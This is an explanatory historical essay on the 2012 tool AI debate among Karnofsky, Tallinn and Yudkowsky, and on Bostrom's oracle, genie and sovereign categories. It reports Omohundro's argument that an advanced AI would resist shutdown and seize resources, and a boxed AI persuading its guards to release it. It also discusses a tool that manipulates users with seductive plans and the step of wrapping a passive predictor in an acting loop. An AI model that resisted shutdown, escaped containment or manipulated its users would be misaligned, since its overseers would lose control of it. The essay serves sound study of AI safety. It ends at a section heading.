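# The 2012 Tool AI Debate and Bostrom's Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns

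## Friendly AI and question-answering machines before 2011

The tool AI debate was about how people should build very capable artificial intelligence. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that such a system should work out the best course of action and show it to a person, who would decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that most of the danger is already present when the system chooses the plan and explains it. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. All three drew on ideas that had circulated for about a decade, mostly in blog posts and conference papers.

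### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can solve problems across most domains at human level or above. A good office worker, for example, can draft a letter, plan a trip and quickly learn an unfamiliar program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do none of these things. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and contrasted it with Deep Blue, which was smart in only one.

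An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out itself. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which picks a path across a room and follows it without anyone approving it first.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that a program can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Suppose a commuter gives 10 to arriving on time and 2 to arriving late. A train that is on time nine days in ten scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and a bus that is on time six days in ten scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Economists call this weighted sum the expected utility, and an agent that maximises it takes the train.

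Search means generating candidate answers or plans and keeping those that score best. Karnofsky's example, in a passage reposted on the discussion site LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It searches for a route but does not drive the car. The two sides later argued over whether searching and acting would stay separate in an AGI.

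### Why a charity evaluator was judging an AI institute

Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher born in 1979, cofounded the Singularity Institute (SI or SIAI), a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The Institute's central idea was Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, was one of its major donors and debated the idea with Karnofsky in 2011.

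Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities accomplish the most good per donation, and most of those charities worked on problems such as disease in poor countries. Karnofsky discussed the Singularity Institute in a short blog post of June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), because, he said, several readers had asked what he thought of donating to it. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

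The comments under that post show why the readers cared. One reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether any charity for people alive today could compete with one that reduced the risk of human extinction even slightly. The philosopher Nick Beckstead estimated that cutting that risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only the 7 billion people already alive. An effort with a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that cut would lower the risk by one in a billion, which would still save seven expected lives. Beckstead believed that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

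Karnofsky was willing to act on very small probabilities. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in that figure. But he could not place the Institute's chance of success above any particular threshold, and he suspected that he stopped going lower only because his brain could not assign a small enough probability to a vague hypothesis. He thought that giving money in that state of mind would mean falling for "Pascal's Mugging", a swindle in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a negligible chance of it seems worth paying for. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he met had based their case on the size of the potential benefit, and that for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

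An argument of this kind depends on whether the Institute's ideas about AI are any good, so Karnofsky had to judge the ideas and could not settle it by counting lives. The Institute had little conventional research for him to go on. According to GiveWell's (2011) notes from an interview that February, the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on topics such as nutrition, and Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Karnofsky said that his knowledge of the subject in 2010 came from talking to Vassar and reading two blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky had made his case about AI in essays.

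### A wish that leaves something out

Bostrom warned in 2003 that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) turned this worry into a thought experiment about the Outcome Pump, a wish-granting device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1.

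In the thought experiment, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user holds up her photograph, lets the scanner match her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which satisfies the specification. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which someone presses it carries a huge penalty. A burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button, which also satisfies the specification.

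Forbidding explosions would still allow the user's mother to fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user wanted her to go on living, healthy and untraumatised, without more harm to other people's lives and property than he would accept on reflection. The distance measure contains none of this, so each patch rules out one path and leaves the others open. Yudkowsky granted that a finite description could in principle contain all of a person's judgments. But that description need not be short, and he concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. A genie that shared all of that morality would be safe and would hardly need to hear the wish.

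The story is about a literal optimiser with an enormous range of options, and it is persuasive for that case. It is less obvious how far it applies to a machine that has learned what people usually mean. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in May 2024 to prevent one misreading. He wrote that he had not claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. His point was about how much one has to put into a system to make it *value* the right thing, since a system can know what its user wanted without optimising for it.

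Karnofsky's map program seems to avoid this problem, since a user who sees "blow up the gas main" on a screen can decline to do it. Two texts from 2008 bear on whether a very capable system would stay that passive.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran the company Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, set out to show that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the accompanying talk, which he gave in Memphis in March 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

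He began with economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel and ending up no better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids such exploitation only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove all of them, unless fixing them took too many resources, and would end up close to the economist's ideal agent.

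The drives follow from there. Better algorithms would help the robot win more games for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to improve itself. Changing its utility function would direct its future efforts toward something other than chess, so by its current standard it should protect that function (Omohundro allowed for a few unusual exceptions). More computers and more energy help with almost any goal. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro later condensed this last step into one line in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it. Scientific American has published the same argument using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee.

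Real chess programs don't try to stop anyone from unplugging them, because they choose only among legal chess moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), on a Utrecht University blog, treats Omohundro's paper as a claim about existing kinds of AI. That is a little unfair, since he wrote of "sufficiently advanced" systems. But he invited that reading by telling his Memphis audience that the claim covered every system discussed at the conference, once powerful enough. Skill at chess does not by itself give a program a model of its own off switch or any means of protecting it. Omohundro's argument is hard to fault for a system that has both and chooses its actions by their effect on a long-run goal.

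The paper's weak point for the later debate is its definition of artificial intelligence. Omohundro wrote in the introduction that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to mean that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". A program that only displays routes does not meet this definition, so the paper cannot show that such a program would develop drives. Karnofsky objected in 2012 that the definition already contained the premise he disputed.

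### Does a question-answerer need goals?

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*, from August 2008, responds to a proposal he said people kept making to him, that a superintelligence should just answer questions. They usually added that it would then need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that the system needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Very few of the strings of text a computer could print are correct answers to a hard question. To find one, the machine has to choose which information to gather, which lines of reasoning to pursue and which candidate answers to discard, and on Yudkowsky's picture it also has to improve its own code until it can do all this. Something has to steer these choices, and he did not mind if people preferred another word to "goal", as long as they admitted that a powerful optimisation process was running.

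He thought people miss this because answering a question feels effortless. When someone asks the time, you glance at your watch and say 7:30, and it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything. You overlook the brain you needed to understand the question and the money spent on the watch.

Yudkowsky's second argument was about consequences. A fully Friendly AI would foresee the effects of its actions and avoid the ones people would hate. If an oracle also foresaw what its answers would do to the world and warned the person asking, its builders would already have solved the problem of Friendly AI. If it did not, humans would be relying on their own foresight to direct powers that no human could have invented. Forbidding the machine to affect the world except through its answers would not help either. A spinning hard drive moves nearby matter by its gravity, so if every outside effect carries an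 infinite penalty, every available option scores minus infinity and the machine has no basis for choosing among them. Yudkowsky claimed that getting an oracle to behave as its designers imagined was itself a large part of the Friendly AI problem, not that an oracle was impossible.

The best objection came from Shane Legg, who two years later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In the comments, Legg described a system that takes in data, updates one huge probability distribution, and halts. People would use it by reading off the probability of one event given another. He compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer. The system would have no subgoals and would not try to get more data. Legg saw the danger in what people might do next, such as modifying the machine slightly to collect its own data and so improve its predictions. Another commenter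 cited Omohundro's paper to argue that even this system would grab resources, and was told that the paper did not apply.

Yudkowsky was "extremely doubtful" but would not say that nobody could build such a device. He argued that to predict the world well, it would have to infer and run arbitrary programs as models of its surroundings. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its model might contain a running unfriendly AI, which could produce output that tempts or manipulates the reader. This danger comes from what a goalless predictor might be simulating, whereas the danger in the essay was that the oracle itself must have goals. The essay's argument establishes that good answers require strong selection among candidates, but not that the selecting process has preferences about anything outside the computer. Legg and Yudkowsky never agreed on that step, and Karnofsky later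 called the key passage vague.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign

By 2008, "Oracle AI" was a familiar enough label for Yudkowsky to complain about people reinventing it. In the same comment thread, he wrote that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, so every year or so Yudkowsky reconsidered how much safety it would provide. Bostrom's 2003 paper had described the idea without using the word "oracle". Its "fettered superintelligence" would run on an isolated computer and communicate only through text, but might still persuade its handlers to release it. As evidence, Bostrom cited a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and another person played its guard. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts, though this is better evidence about human guards than about machines.

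The term "genie" comes from literature about wishes. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay opens by describing three kinds of genie: one that can safely be told to do what the user should wish for, one for which no wish is safe, and one too weak or stupid to matter. He applied the word to anything that grants wishes, including the mindless Outcome Pump.

People on both sides of the question also used the word "tool". Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a general superintelligence should not necessarily be thought of as "a mere tool", since it could make its own plans and might be better described as an autonomous agent, although he allowed that specialised systems confined to a restricted set of problems might be feasible. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* took the opposite view nearly four years before Karnofsky's post. He told Yudkowsky that his own proposal was "not a superintelligence, it's a tool", in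 principle the same as Google with better algorithms, and that nothing in it could have a motive.

The term "sovereign" came later than "oracle" and "genie". All three appear in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. It cites a longer companion piece by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which it dates to 2011. The paper defines a genie as an AI that tries to achieve its owner's wishes, a sovereign as one that acts on its own goals, and an oracle as one that only answers questions. A footnote gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name for an oracle, so the word already suggested a dangerous mind under guard. Bostrom's 2014 book used the word more broadly. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle there could be either a rational agent restricted to answering questions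 or a tool that is not much like an agent.

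## Karnofsky's proposal, 2011 to May 2012

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute by telephone. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the argument by email until 24 June and agreed to publish the whole exchange. It appeared as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), which opens with an edited transcript of the call. In the emails Karnofsky worked out the tool AI proposal in detail and wrote it out as a short program. His essay of May 2012 refers readers to them for the details.

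### The call and the arithmetic example

Karnofsky thought the Institute was working on its problem too early, and compared this to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance that humanity would die in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure whether or not the timing is good. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that this comparison overstated how well they understood the situation. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

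The Institute's supporters worried about a "hard takeoff", a jump to superhuman AI too fast for people to react to. Karnofsky pointed out that a computer able to calculate how the world would look after different actions could simply report the results. He saw no reason why this should be infeasible, and noted that some people called it "Oracle AI". Tallinn answered that the calculation would also have to be safe, because a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check an answer. He thought such side effects would be very hard to rule out in a system that could inspect and rewrite its own code. Karnofsky saw this as one more assumption, since the Institute's work would matter only if there were both a hard takeoff and one that came from a computer rewriting itself.

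Two days later, Karnofsky described how a hard takeoff could happen without a computer rewriting its own code. Once people worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers became far better at it than humans practically overnight, because they ran procedures that humans understood, only faster and more reliably. He imagined the same happening with prediction. If people understood well enough how to turn data into predictions, they could program a computer to do it, and it would immediately predict far better than they could.

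Tallinn said that he had not considered this case. On 13 May he wrote that such a predictor could turn out in three ways:

1. It cannot foresee what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Then it is not really more powerful than its creators, and there is no takeoff.
2. It can foresee this better than its developers, makes the changes, and becomes more powerful still. This is the runaway self-improvement that the Institute feared.
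3. It could work out improvements to itself but refrains from making them.

At first Tallinn assumed that the third system would need protective mechanisms to hold it back, and that groups like the Institute should design them. Karnofsky replied with two lines of code, one that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and one that prints it. He could not see why such a program would need a protective mechanism. Tallinn agreed that his own wording had been too narrow, since a system might also refrain because it had no drive to improve itself, but he still thought the third system was dangerous.

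### The program, line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller version of what he called the Google Maps AGI. It works as follows:

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it. Karnofsky wanted the part that interprets the request to be about as good as a human at understanding what a speaker wants.
2. It goes through a list of all possible actions, one at a time.
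3. For each action, it predicts the outcome from a data set larger than any human could process. The list and the data set are both fixed.
4. It scores the predicted outcome with the utility function. If the score beats the best one so far, the program keeps that action as the new leader.
5. After the last action, it reports the leader through a display like that of Google Maps, which splits the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

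In an invented example, a mayor asks how to reduce flu in her town next winter. On the first run, the utility function subtracts one point for each flu case. On the second, it also subtracts one point for every ten school days pupils miss.

| Action | Flu cases | School days lost | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put up posters | 7,500 | 0 | −7,500 | −7,500 |
| Offer free vaccines | 4,000 | 0 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
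| Close schools in January | 3,000 | 40,000 | −3,000 | −7,000 |

The program first recommends closing the schools. The mayor sees on the display that this would mean 40,000 lost days of school, so she revises her request to account for them, and the program recommends the vaccines instead.

This was Karnofsky's answer to the Outcome Pump, a machine in a 2007 Yudkowsky essay that grants wishes literally. Tallinn had cited the essay against Karnofsky, who thought it applied well to an AI designed to bring about an outcome, but not to his program, which was designed only to report. A request that left something out would produce a bad suggestion, which the user could correct by adding a constraint. That works as long as the user can see what is wrong with it. The mayor would notice closed schools but might miss a harm that the display didn't show.

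Karnofsky claimed that only the prediction function had to do something beyond the abilities of current humans and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn said the prediction function did. He had already asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. The oracle would need powerful subsystems working towards an answer, and it might know the laws of physics better than people do. Tallinn wanted to know what would guarantee that this work had no harmful side effects. In June he called the prediction function "a rug" that all potential issues were swept under, because he and Karnofsky had defined the whole system as an AGI and the prediction function was the part that made it one.

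Karnofsky replied that anyone comparing several actions must be able to estimate each one's consequences without performing it, as people do all the time. He pictured a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction, and he did not see how calculating that prediction could interfere with the world.

His program shows that software can plan without containing an instruction to carry out the plan. Whether the program is harmless depends on how its prediction function works, and he specified only the function's inputs and outputs. An ordinary formula would be as harmless as he said. A function that had to decide how to investigate a hard question would be closer to the system Tallinn feared, and the program doesn't rule out such a function. Yudkowsky criticised the code in his reply of June 2012.

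### The master program

Tallinn also objected that even if the predictor was completely passive, anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the packets to send to the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, then sends them. The master program needs no intelligence, because the predictor supplies all of it. It could also request improvements to the predictor's code and install them, which would make the system the self-improving one from Tallinn's second scenario. He added that nobody had to intend harm, since a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question could be enough.

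On 25 May he put this in terms from Bostrom's "upcoming book", which sorted AGIs into oracles, genies and sovereigns. He asked whether it would be rather trivial to turn the Google Maps AGI into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". He said that a loop that could only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. But he knew the argument that such a system would find a way to overpower people, as people had worked out how to kill elephants, and thought it was probably correct.

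Karnofsky largely granted the technical point, and most of his answers were about what people would do. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which he thought was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected people to connect software to something that acts only once they were very confident that it was safe. He thought an unethical owner would have no reason to do it either, since such a person would ask the machine how to take over the world, then carry out the plan himself, and would especially not want to let the AGI loose to rewrite itself.

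Karnofsky called his proposed machine "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe if the user had good intentions and was willing to let other people impose checks. Tallinn accepted that Friendly AI research would probably not help much once such a machine existed, but he thought the research could still make it more likely that someone built a Friendly AI first.

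Tallinn also pointed out that groups with competing machines would face enormous pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this very relevant, because he expected the first reckless person to switch on such a machine to win with or without self-modification. This answer does not address the less dramatic possibility that a careful company might connect the master program just because it was losing customers to a rival whose system did not stop to ask. In 2011 neither man had much evidence about how tempting this would be.

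### How far apart they ended up

On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position as a probability. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that, barring a catastrophe, the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. If these three claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.7% for the combination to reach 99%, and at 90% each the combination would reach only about 73%. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10% simply because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

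Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but was close enough for the time being. He objected that people can rephrase any prediction as a long chain of conditions, and he thought the scenario in which the Institute's work turned out useful had too many. He thought it most likely that specialised AI systems would overtake the Institute's work before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that these conversations would seem silly in 50 years. He gave AGI scenarios a relatively small share of the total probability, and most of that share went to the Google Maps AGI.

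Over the following year the idea became more important to him. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal retrospective from 2016, he recalled that none of the Institute's supporters he spoke to could explain well why AGI would be an agent, while friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He had also wondered for years why so few experts shared the Institute's concerns. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he wrote that he had guessed the experts had strong reasons they were not bothering to explain, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason.

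### The definitions in the 2012 essay

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, a year and a day after the call. In it, he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors, although he took sole responsibility for the specific arguments. The wiki entry *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term in this essay.

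In his definitions, tools and agents both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given an existing data set, D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, showing what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. In the flu example, P is the score and A is the vaccination campaign. An agent would order the vaccines, while a tool would show the mayor the table.

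Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. His own 2011 program has a function named utility_function, but it only ranks predicted outcomes, and nothing in the program chooses the report's wording for its effect on the user. This is why he called it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something, and why he saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone. He acknowledged that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as one could to any set of actions, but said that no single parameter of this kind drove Google Maps.

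The safety claim depends on whether programmers can separate the first step from the second. Karnofsky wrote that they could with most or all modern software. His examples included Watson, the IBM program that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson gave its answers aloud on the show, but it could instead display its top candidates with a score for each. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence always involves considering several actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

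### Separating the steps in a route planner

Suppose a route planner, like the one in Karnofsky's example, finds three routes to the station, which take 21 minutes through a village, 22 by motorway and 25 by ring road. It draws the village route on a screen. To turn it into an agent, a programmer replaces the instruction to draw the route with one that sends it to a self-driving car. The search doesn't change, so finding a route and acting on it are separable, as Karnofsky said. But this also makes the tool easy to turn into an agent, and Tallinn's point about the master program was that someone would do so.

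Real route planners work less neatly than Karnofsky describes. A town on a ten-by-ten-block grid has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, so a practical program extends the promising partial routes and drops the others early. It therefore considers and scores routes at the same time. This doesn't weaken his argument, because the planning still finishes before the driving starts.

Traffic is a harder case. If the planner shows the village route to 2,000 drivers, the village will jam and the trip may take 40 minutes. An engineer could improve the forecast by having the program predict how drivers will respond to its advice. The program would then choose what to display partly by its predicted effects, so showing a route would become an action that it scores. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that the prediction function could likewise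 forecast either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the computer recommends it. Karnofsky's two-step definition does not specify which he meant.

*Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, appeared five days after the essay and took this to an extreme. A tool might keep revising its list of plans as it foresaw how its readers would react, until the only stable list contained a single plan so seductive that they felt compelled to choose it. The post raised this only as a possibility. An ordinary route planner does not do this, because it looks for a short trip and does not model its user. But a system that could predict the effects of any action would have to be good at predicting people.

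The scoring has also changed since Karnofsky described it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) presents a method that infers people's preferences from the trips they take, and reports routes that are 16–24% better by its measure of quality. The driver can still refuse the route, so planning and driving remain separate. But a route's score is harder to explain when it comes from millions of recorded trips than when it comes from a rule an engineer wrote.

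Karnofsky expected a tool AGI to give people "transparent views" into its reasoning, but by 2016 he had become doubtful. In the longer retrospective published by Open Philanthropy, he wrote that two methods had changed his mind: deep learning, in which large networks learn from examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Both seemed to make this kind of transparency extremely hard to achieve. With reinforcement learning, it also seemed that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

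Route planning also leaves an unusual amount of time for a person to check the result. A program finds a route in seconds, and the drive takes half an hour, so the driver can easily look the route over first. When a task requires action too fast for a person to review, the tool version is easy to write but close to useless. Steering, for example, needs many small corrections every second. A programmer could make a self-driving car print each correction instead of making it, but nobody could read them and turn the wheel in time. Another commenter under the reposted objection gave high-frequency trading and aircraft autopilots as cases where computers already act for themselves, because of advantages such as speed.

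### Tools, oracles and the default picture of AGI

In a 2011 phone call, Karnofsky described his idea as what some people call "Oracle AI", and in an email that May he called the Google Maps AGI "a form of Oracle". In the essay, he insisted that a tool was different from an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an Unfriendly AI with its own goals, kept in a box by people who hoped to control it by force. He knew of another version, whose carefully designed utility function made it "wish" to answer helpfully, but he thought that function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool, as he described it, had no motivations. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but this would be an ordinary mistake rather than an attempt to deceive.

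Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default. Practically all software to date could run as a tool, and usually did, and it kept overtaking humans in surprising new domains. He saw no reason to expect this pattern to break. Some commenters offered counterexamples, such as scripts that check servers and send an email when something is wrong, or a robot that cleans the living room. These examples show that people already liked having small agents in 2012, but they do not refute the claim that almost any program *can* run as a tool, which was the part he needed for his safety argument.

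He also directed an argument at the Institute, whose plan to give an AGI a Friendly utility function assumes that programmers can deliberately design that function and put it into the machine. Programmers with that much control should also be able to replace the instruction to execute a plan with an instruction to communicate it. They might not be able to do this with some kinds of AGI, such as a copy of a human brain that nobody understood, but Friendliness theory would mostly be useless for those as well.

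I think this is the best argument in the essay, because the Institute could not easily reject it without giving up its own plan.

It is less reassuring about an AGI that people train on examples rather than design by hand, because then the tool proposal and Friendliness theory could both fail.

Karnofsky suggested that a tool AGI could be so useful for thinking about Friendly AI, the Institute's own problem, that it would make all earlier theory on the subject moot. It would also let people test a utility function without switching on an agent that had it. They could ask the tool what such an agent would do, correct the function and ask again. In the emails he had gone further and imagined a specialised "philosopher AI", superhuman only at philosophy, which could quickly overtake the Institute's existing work.

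The test depends on how accurate the tool's predictions are and how well people understand them. It is also open to a worry Yudkowsky raised with Shane Legg in 2008, that a machine asked to predict an unfriendly AI might have to run a working model of one. Karnofsky did not discuss that possibility in the essay.

### Self-improvement, data collection and the race for power

Karnofsky answered three objections that he had often heard in conversation. One was that AGI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims, arguing that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far, and that a programmer could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or stop at a set level of intelligence, and end up with a better tool.

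He also thought that the ability to self-improve would come with AGI or after it. In the 2011 emails, he argued that a program can teach itself chess by trial and error because the rules are known and games are easy to simulate, but that learning general intelligence this way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the entire world. Without one, programmers would have to understand general intelligence well enough to tell the machine which changes to its code were improvements, and with that understanding they could build the Google Maps AGI directly. He added that human prediction came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, so even a very intelligent machine might not easily improve on it.

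Tallinn thought there was plenty of room to improve on human cognition, which evolved recently, from unsuitable materials, and was selected for the survival of genes. A machine might also have abilities that people lack, such as following extremely long chains of inference. Software teams are always looking for programming talent, and he expected them to put an early AGI to work on its own development. Karnofsky was willing to bet that they would do this only in clearly safe ways, such as asking the AGI for suggestions and considering them. That keeps people in charge only as long as they can judge the suggestions. After several rounds they might be installing code that none of them could have written or properly checked, and limiting the number of rounds would not help.

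The second objection was that a tool might need to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can suggest what to collect and explain why. He allowed it a few simple, safe actions chosen in advance, such as querying a Google API. People could also stop reviewing some steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

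This is a sensible way to introduce new software, and it gave Karnofsky the experiments he thought the Institute's plan lacked. It also gradually turns a tool into an agent, because each review that people drop is one more action the system takes without approval. Karnofsky did not say when people should stop dropping reviews.

The third objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky did not deny this, but argued that anyone who did so would be ignoring the conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow the project down to add Friendliness theory. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable criticism of the Institute, but it does not show that tools would prevail over agents. It also assumes that whoever builds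 an agent is greedy or reckless, when a developer might sincerely believe that the agent was safe enough.

### The 90% estimate

Karnofsky preferred tools partly because he had little faith in the alternative. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built an AGI far more intelligent than any human and had developed a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, the Institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world, the probability of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would cause was over 90%.

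He admitted he had no tight argument for this number. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography, where even after decades of practice experts still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger. The programmers might specify exactly the values they intended, only for those values to prove catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated. Or the utility function might be fine, but the AGI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these places would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe.

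The examples reflected Karnofsky's general belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. His estimate therefore applies to people releasing an all-powerful agent based on an untested theory, not to AI in general. He separately gave a probability of over 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. From these two estimates, he concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to increase that risk.

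Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the Institute had officially approved. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had already seen a draft. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

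## Yudkowsky's reply of June 2012

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) appeared on LessWrong a month after Karnofsky's essay. Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed to it, but Yudkowsky took responsibility for the final text. He dealt almost entirely with tool AI and left most of Karnofsky's other criticisms to colleagues. His own name for the proposal was a "non-self-modifying planning oracle", a program that works out plans and reports them but never rewrites its own code. He made four points:

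1. Building a safe planning oracle would take nearly the same skills, and much of the same research, as building a safe agent.
2. Planning oracles have hidden dangers, which become visible when someone tries to replace the English description with mathematics.
3. Tool AI is not such an obvious idea that the Institute was negligent in failing to discuss it.
4. The world needs people who work on Friendly AI full time, if only to judge proposals like this one.

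A reader summarized the post in a short list, which Yudkowsky said looked pretty good. Another reader asked whether that meant he had written ten times too much. Examples make up most of the post, and the second point depends on them.

### Oranges and bananas

Karnofsky believed that a tool AGI would make the Institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn had argued in an email of May 2011 that the work would still matter, partly because the developers of such a machine would benefit from safety tools and techniques. Yudkowsky had the impression that Tallinn had let Karnofsky's claim pass, and he wanted to deny it emphatically. He compared it to supposing that someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not do the same job for a banana company. An agent and a planning oracle differ in what they do with a plan, but both need a model of the world, and the designers of either have to work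 out how the program finds its user in that model. The program receives only a stream of numbers from a keyboard or a camera, so someone has to specify which part of its model of what causes those numbers is the person whose wishes are supposed to count.

If the team gave up self-modification, it would have less need for people trained in the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves. But Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could design a smarter-than-human oracle without having it improve itself along the way.

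Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to Karnofsky's idea of a "philosopher AI" that could quickly overtake the Institute. He argued that a machine that could reliably answer philosophical questions could also answer "What AI should we build?", so building one would be as hard as the original problem. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they understood how it found them, and he thought nobody understood philosophy that well.

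The first point depends on the second. It is reasonable if a planning oracle is as intricate as Yudkowsky supposed, but if the oracle is more like a very good route planner, ordinary software engineers could build it and his team would have little to add.

### From English to mathematics

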